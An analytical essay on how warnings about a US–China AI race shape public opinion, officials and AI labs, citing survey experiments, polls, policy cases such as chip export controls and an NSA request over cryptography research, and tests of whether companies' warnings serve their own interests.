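In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The agency also wanted to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the NSA, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The labs had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

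The NSA's duties conflict here. It protects American government systems, which need strong encryption, and it spies on foreign ones, which is easier if their encryption has a flaw that only the agency knows about. There is no public evidence that the agency wanted to exploit these findings, and it had a good defensive reason to worry about them. If a lab publishes an attack before people can replace the broken method, criminals and foreign spies can use it. But under the arrangement the NSA asked for, a spy agency would have learned of each new weakness early, while the people relying on the encryption didn't know about it. Musk had worried in 2016 that an intelligence agency would steal advanced AI, but the NSA could have obtained some of the technology's most valuable results without stealing anything.

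Anthropic and OpenAI answered on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They announced no pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Outsiders can't judge whether the threat is immediate, because the labs are keeping the evidence secret.

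Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, agreed that researchers should disclose such findings carefully. But in her essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, she argued against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If Chinese models are only months behind, a foreign agency may soon find the same weaknesses and have no reason to tell anyone. Secrecy then helps only if people use the time to repair their systems, and engineers can't repair a flaw they haven't heard of. Dissidents have even more reason than banks to want these repairs, since encryption is one of the few things that keep their government from reading their messages.

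## What studies show about the warning's effect

In September 2026 Bessent argued that America could not pause AI because China would not, and Amodei limited his own slowdown to what the American lead allowed. Researchers had worried for years about the effects of such arguments. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) wrote that talk of a race, like an actual race, could encourage people to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely.

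Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, returned to the subject in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. The paper lists the assumptions behind the belief that the winner of an AI race could dominate everyone else, including that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader can then keep its advantage indefinitely. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he granted that AI might plausibly reach such a point. He used "fiction" to describe the story that the United States and China are racing toward it. In an article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued that China's leaders had not made AGI a national goal and mainly wanted businesses to adopt AI.

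Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* supports this with Chinese documents. The government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and in the five-year plan of March 2026 the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing also has not gathered the country's compute into one project, which would be hard to hide. This is good evidence about present policy, but weaker evidence about what Beijing would do if a Chinese company came close to AGI, as the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to. A government can also use AI to find dissidents without wanting AGI.

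Neither of Ó hÉigeartaigh's papers settles how much the warning changes what people think or do. Researchers have studied its effect on the public most closely. The evidence about officials is mainly case histories, and there is hardly any evidence about the labs.

### Public opinion

The randomized experiment closest to the question is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a survey report published in January 2019. All participants read that the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. Some then read one of three short news articles. In one, a national security official wanted America to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. In another, Musk warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. In the third, the physicist Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and wanted AI to serve all of humanity. The researchers then asked whether America should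 spend more on military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

The article about staying ahead of China barely changed people's answers. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military spending by 27%. But the people who read no article had also read about an arms race, so the experiment measured the effect of one more argument rather than the effect of hearing about the race for the first time. Support for military spending and support for cooperation were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), and many people wanted both.

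Hostile language can make cooperation less popular. Falcucci cited research of this kind when he criticized Amodei's description of China, though he acknowledged that it concerned the public, not political leaders. In *The cost of dehumanization*, Ghosn and Bayram (2025) tested this effect on 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2018. Participants read about a fictional senator who had changed his mind and now wanted to work with Iran against the terrorist group ISIS. In half the versions, he had simply ruled out cooperation before. In the others, he had called Iran's government an apocalyptic cult and compared any agreement with it to one with the devil.

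When the senator was a Republican, the insults lowered average support for cooperation from 2.85 to 2.45 on a scale of 1 to 4, and the estimated share of people strongly in favor from 20% to 9%. In the paper's regression, the insults cut the odds of a more favorable answer by about 59% for a Republican senator and 27% for a Democratic one. These are large effects for a few words in a news story. Amodei's language about China, such as "grave danger", falls between the senator's two versions in harshness, so its effect is probably smaller. Americans may also feel differently about China than about Iran.

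Two other experiments are too small to add much. Zhang and Zu, in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, asked 199 Americans whether the government should encourage a technology, and varied who owned it. For advanced technology, average support was 3.5 if the owner was American, 2.9 if it was from a friendly country and 2.6 if it was from a competitor. This was a pilot for a study of 2,200 people in the United States and 2,200 in China. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a LessWrong post, the experimenter had half of a group of 42 Telegram channel members imagine a Chinese breakthrough in AI, then asked all 42 to estimate the chances of cooperation between the two countries.

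Ordinary polls, which have much larger samples, show that Americans want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 people to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, and 72% chose 6 or more. The same share rated their concern about a Chinese lead at 6 or more. Support looks weaker in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which gave 3,488 adults a choice of words instead of numbers. In that poll, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, and 22% called it not too important or not important at all.

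Pew also found that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, which is the reverse of what Amodei and most other participants in the debate believe. Years of warnings may not explain this, because the 2019 GovAI report had already found that slightly more Americans gave a rating of at least above average to China's AI research than to their own country's. RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about a Chinese lead, and concluded that the worry came from people's general view of China. The warning may mostly appeal to a fear that people already had.

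That fear does not seem to make voters want weaker rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slowed, while 9% wanted development to go as fast as possible. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, promotes American technological leadership and had little reason to want this result. The survey question did not mention China, but Change Research did when it polled 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports that most still preferred stricter rules, even if these might give China the lead. A year earlier, the same firm had found majorities for both stricter rules and slowing China down.

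Some evidence points the other way. America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling group, found in an older survey that more people feared the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI than feared rapid development at home. It concluded that the threat could weaken support for restrictions, though people who wanted rapid development were still a minority. None of these pollsters reported testing the warning's effect by asking a random half of the sample about safety rules alone, asking the other half about the same rules with a warning about China, and comparing the answers.

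The security argument can also win support for regulation. The AI Policy Institute, which publishes polls to influence AI policy, asked 1,007 likely voters eight questions about oversight, and between 59% and 78% were in favor on each. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that more Republicans than Democrats supported export controls (72% to 61%) and national-security testing of the strongest models (65% to 56%). But national-security testing also had the least support of the eight overall. The questions differed in both proposal and wording, so it's unclear how much the word "security" contributed to support.

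The effect of a warning also depends on who gives it. Engagious (2026) tested messages about catastrophic AI risks that relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found them fairly convincing and conservatives did not, but people supported the six policies in the test whether or not they worried about catastrophe. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed about 6,200 Americans, many of them from Republican states, statements by public figures without the speakers' names. David Sacks's call to cut red tape so that American companies win got 35% agreement and 21% disagreement. Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI was installing "a rich and powerful elite" got 44% agreement. Toscano and Stone's institute campaigns against blocking state AI laws, and the two statements differ in too many ways for a reliable comparison. Still, the fear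 of a takeover by Americans seems to be at least as persuasive as the wish for American companies to win.

### Lawmakers and officials

The warning has been less effective in Washington than Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, suggested to Transformer: "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

The warning failed in 2017, when Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Republican leaders twice tried to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and supporters often argued that this was necessary to beat China. Both attempts failed, as Toscano and Stone recount, and Trump issued an executive order instead.

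In another case the policy came before the argument. After Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, David Sacks cited DeepSeek's R1 model as proof that Trump had been right. But DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked the order, and he had promised to revoke it during his campaign. In 2024 Andreessen's investment firm paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

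The chip controls of October 2022 are the best candidate for a policy that the fear produced. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces them to several people who overlapped at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had researched threats to humanity's survival at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra. The controls cost American companies sales, so it's hard to explain them as a favor to the chip industry. But even here the evidence consists of careers and interviews, which can't show whether the controls would have been adopted without the warning. The Trump administration later used the same rivalry with China to justify selling it more chips, which suggests that fear of China may get a policy onto the agenda without determining what the policy is.

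Companies can use the warning about China to support very different proposals. In March 2025, OpenAI sent the Trump administration advice on the coming AI Action Plan. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, which OpenAI used to support every proposal it made, including faster data center construction, more government use of AI and freedom to train on copyrighted work. The final plan adopted the first two aims but did not address copyright, so mentioning China was not enough to get a proposal adopted. A simpler explanation is that Trump's advisers already wanted data centers and government adoption. The count also covers only one company, and a comparison with submissions on subjects unrelated to China would better show how unusual it was.

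Others cite the same rivalry with China for quite different aims. AI Now Institute, which criticizes the power of big technology companies, says the industry uses it to oppose antitrust and privacy rules and to get public money. According to ArcaMax, Representative Brett Guthrie cited China to argue for faster reviews of broadband projects. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* uses the rivalry to argue for federal AI standards, on the grounds that Americans won't adopt technology they don't trust.

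In the 1990s, the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues developed a theory of how such arguments work. They call the process securitization. A speaker with authority presents something as a threat to the survival of a state or a way of life, and says that the threat justifies measures people would normally reject. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts it. On this view, something becomes a security issue because people treat it as one, which may or may not match the real danger.

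Hegseth's order to build AI into a range of military systems, quoted by Lawfare, is an American example. He wrote that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Accepting weapons software that may not do what its makers intended is the kind of measure the theory describes. Hegseth does not explain there what defeat would mean, but Vance did when he warned that Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. The audience is harder to identify, because Hegseth's subordinates had to obey whether or not he convinced them, while Congress and the public could still object.

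China's version is milder, at least in public. The computer scientist Wen Gao wrote in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). In that line he treats AI as a contest between states, but he doesn't claim that China's survival is at stake or ask for exceptional measures. The same newspaper printed an article in which China's economic planners compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites scholars who think that talk of a race has nevertheless made Chinese rules more permissive, to give domestic companies an advantage. Securitization theory can't confirm this, because it is a method for classifying statements and doesn't measure what caused a rule.

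American rhetoric may also affect officials and researchers in China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its plan, which begins by describing a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is one person's remark, but surveys of Americans would miss any such harm from the warning.

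### How the labs act

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear that race talk leads developers to neglect safety is plausible but very hard to test. American labs compete with each other for customers, staff and investors, and they would be in a hurry even if China had no AI industry. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that the real race to AGI was between American companies. A researcher could separate the two pressures by comparing how long labs test their models after a strong Chinese release and after an equally strong American one. The labs have most of the records this study would need.

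The known cases are mixed. China was at most a secondary reason for OpenAI's founders to leave the nonprofit model in 2017. In 2026 fear of authoritarian states kept Amodei from proposing a full stop, but fear of theft was also one reason Anthropic delayed training a model. The warning may therefore lead labs to spend more on security while giving them a reason to slow down less for other kinds of safety.

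The success of open Chinese models has also changed American companies' decisions about open source, including OpenAI's, according to The Wire China. The companies were responding to products that customers liked, and they might have done the same even if nobody had warned about a dictator controlling AI.

### Whether the warning serves the speaker

Companies that warn about China usually want something from Washington. If the warning only served their business, their positions should follow their revenue.

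| Company | Relevant business | Position | Fits its interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells AI chips | Allow more chip sales to China; support open models | Yes |
| AMD | Sells AI chips | Control the most advanced chips but spread American technology abroad | Mostly |
| Palantir and Scale AI | Sell AI services to the military | Spend more on military AI | Yes |
| Anthropic | Sells access to closed models | Keep chips from China; test all powerful models; slow the leading labs | Partly |
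| OpenAI and Google | Sell access to mostly closed models | Support open weights | Not obviously |

In the dispute over chips, the executives' positions fit their companies' commercial interests. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei says that selling the chips to China is "mortgaging our future as a country", while AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, wants other countries to build on American technology. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and AMD could sell to them. The government also had a stake, because the Trump administration planned to take 15% of the revenue from such sales.

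Open weights fit the theory less well. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that a company's income helps predict its position, since Nvidia gains from every model that needs chips. But OpenAI and Google also signed the July letter. They may have wanted to please customers, and they gave up nothing by signing, but a theory that can explain any position by finding a motive afterward doesn't predict much.

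Even a perfect match between beliefs and financial interests would not prove insincerity, because the belief can come first. People who believe AI will decide wars are more likely to start companies that sell it to armies. Aschenbrenner's hedge fund is evidence that he believed in the AI boom, but it is weak evidence about whether he feared a Chinese dictatorship, because the fund makes money from the boom whoever wins.

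A self-interested warning is weak evidence that a threat is real, but it isn't evidence that the threat is false. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks a threat has a 20% chance of being real. If a company that profits from the warning would issue it 90% of the time when the threat is real and 60% of the time when it isn't, hearing the warning should raise the estimate to only about 27%. If a company that loses money by speaking would issue the warning 50% of the time when the threat is real and 5% of the time when it isn't, the estimate should rise to about 71%. A company's motives matter much less when it offers evidence that others can check, such as records of fake accounts.

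The best evidence that people mean this warning is that they accept losses because of it. Anthropic turned away Chinese-owned customers in 2025, and the next year it lost its Pentagon business over limits on surveillance and weapons. Both decisions cost it sales, although they also helped its reputation for caution. Private statements also help, since speakers have less reason to pose among colleagues. Musk's 2017 letter about China was private, and he probably meant it. This test suits Altman's claim to the intelligence officials better, because investigators could compare it with what he was telling his co-founders about China that year.

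Another useful check is whether a speaker's position changes with his interests. In 2016, while Facebook was courting the Chinese government, Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square. Two years later, testifying to the Senate after a privacy scandal, he warned that restricting American companies in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. He may have learned something about China in between, but both positions suited his company at the time.

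The last check is whether the proposed policy would reduce the danger. Protecting weights would make it harder for a foreign government to steal a model. Letting OpenAI train on copyrighted books might improve its models, but it would not stop a spy from copying the models or a president from misusing them.
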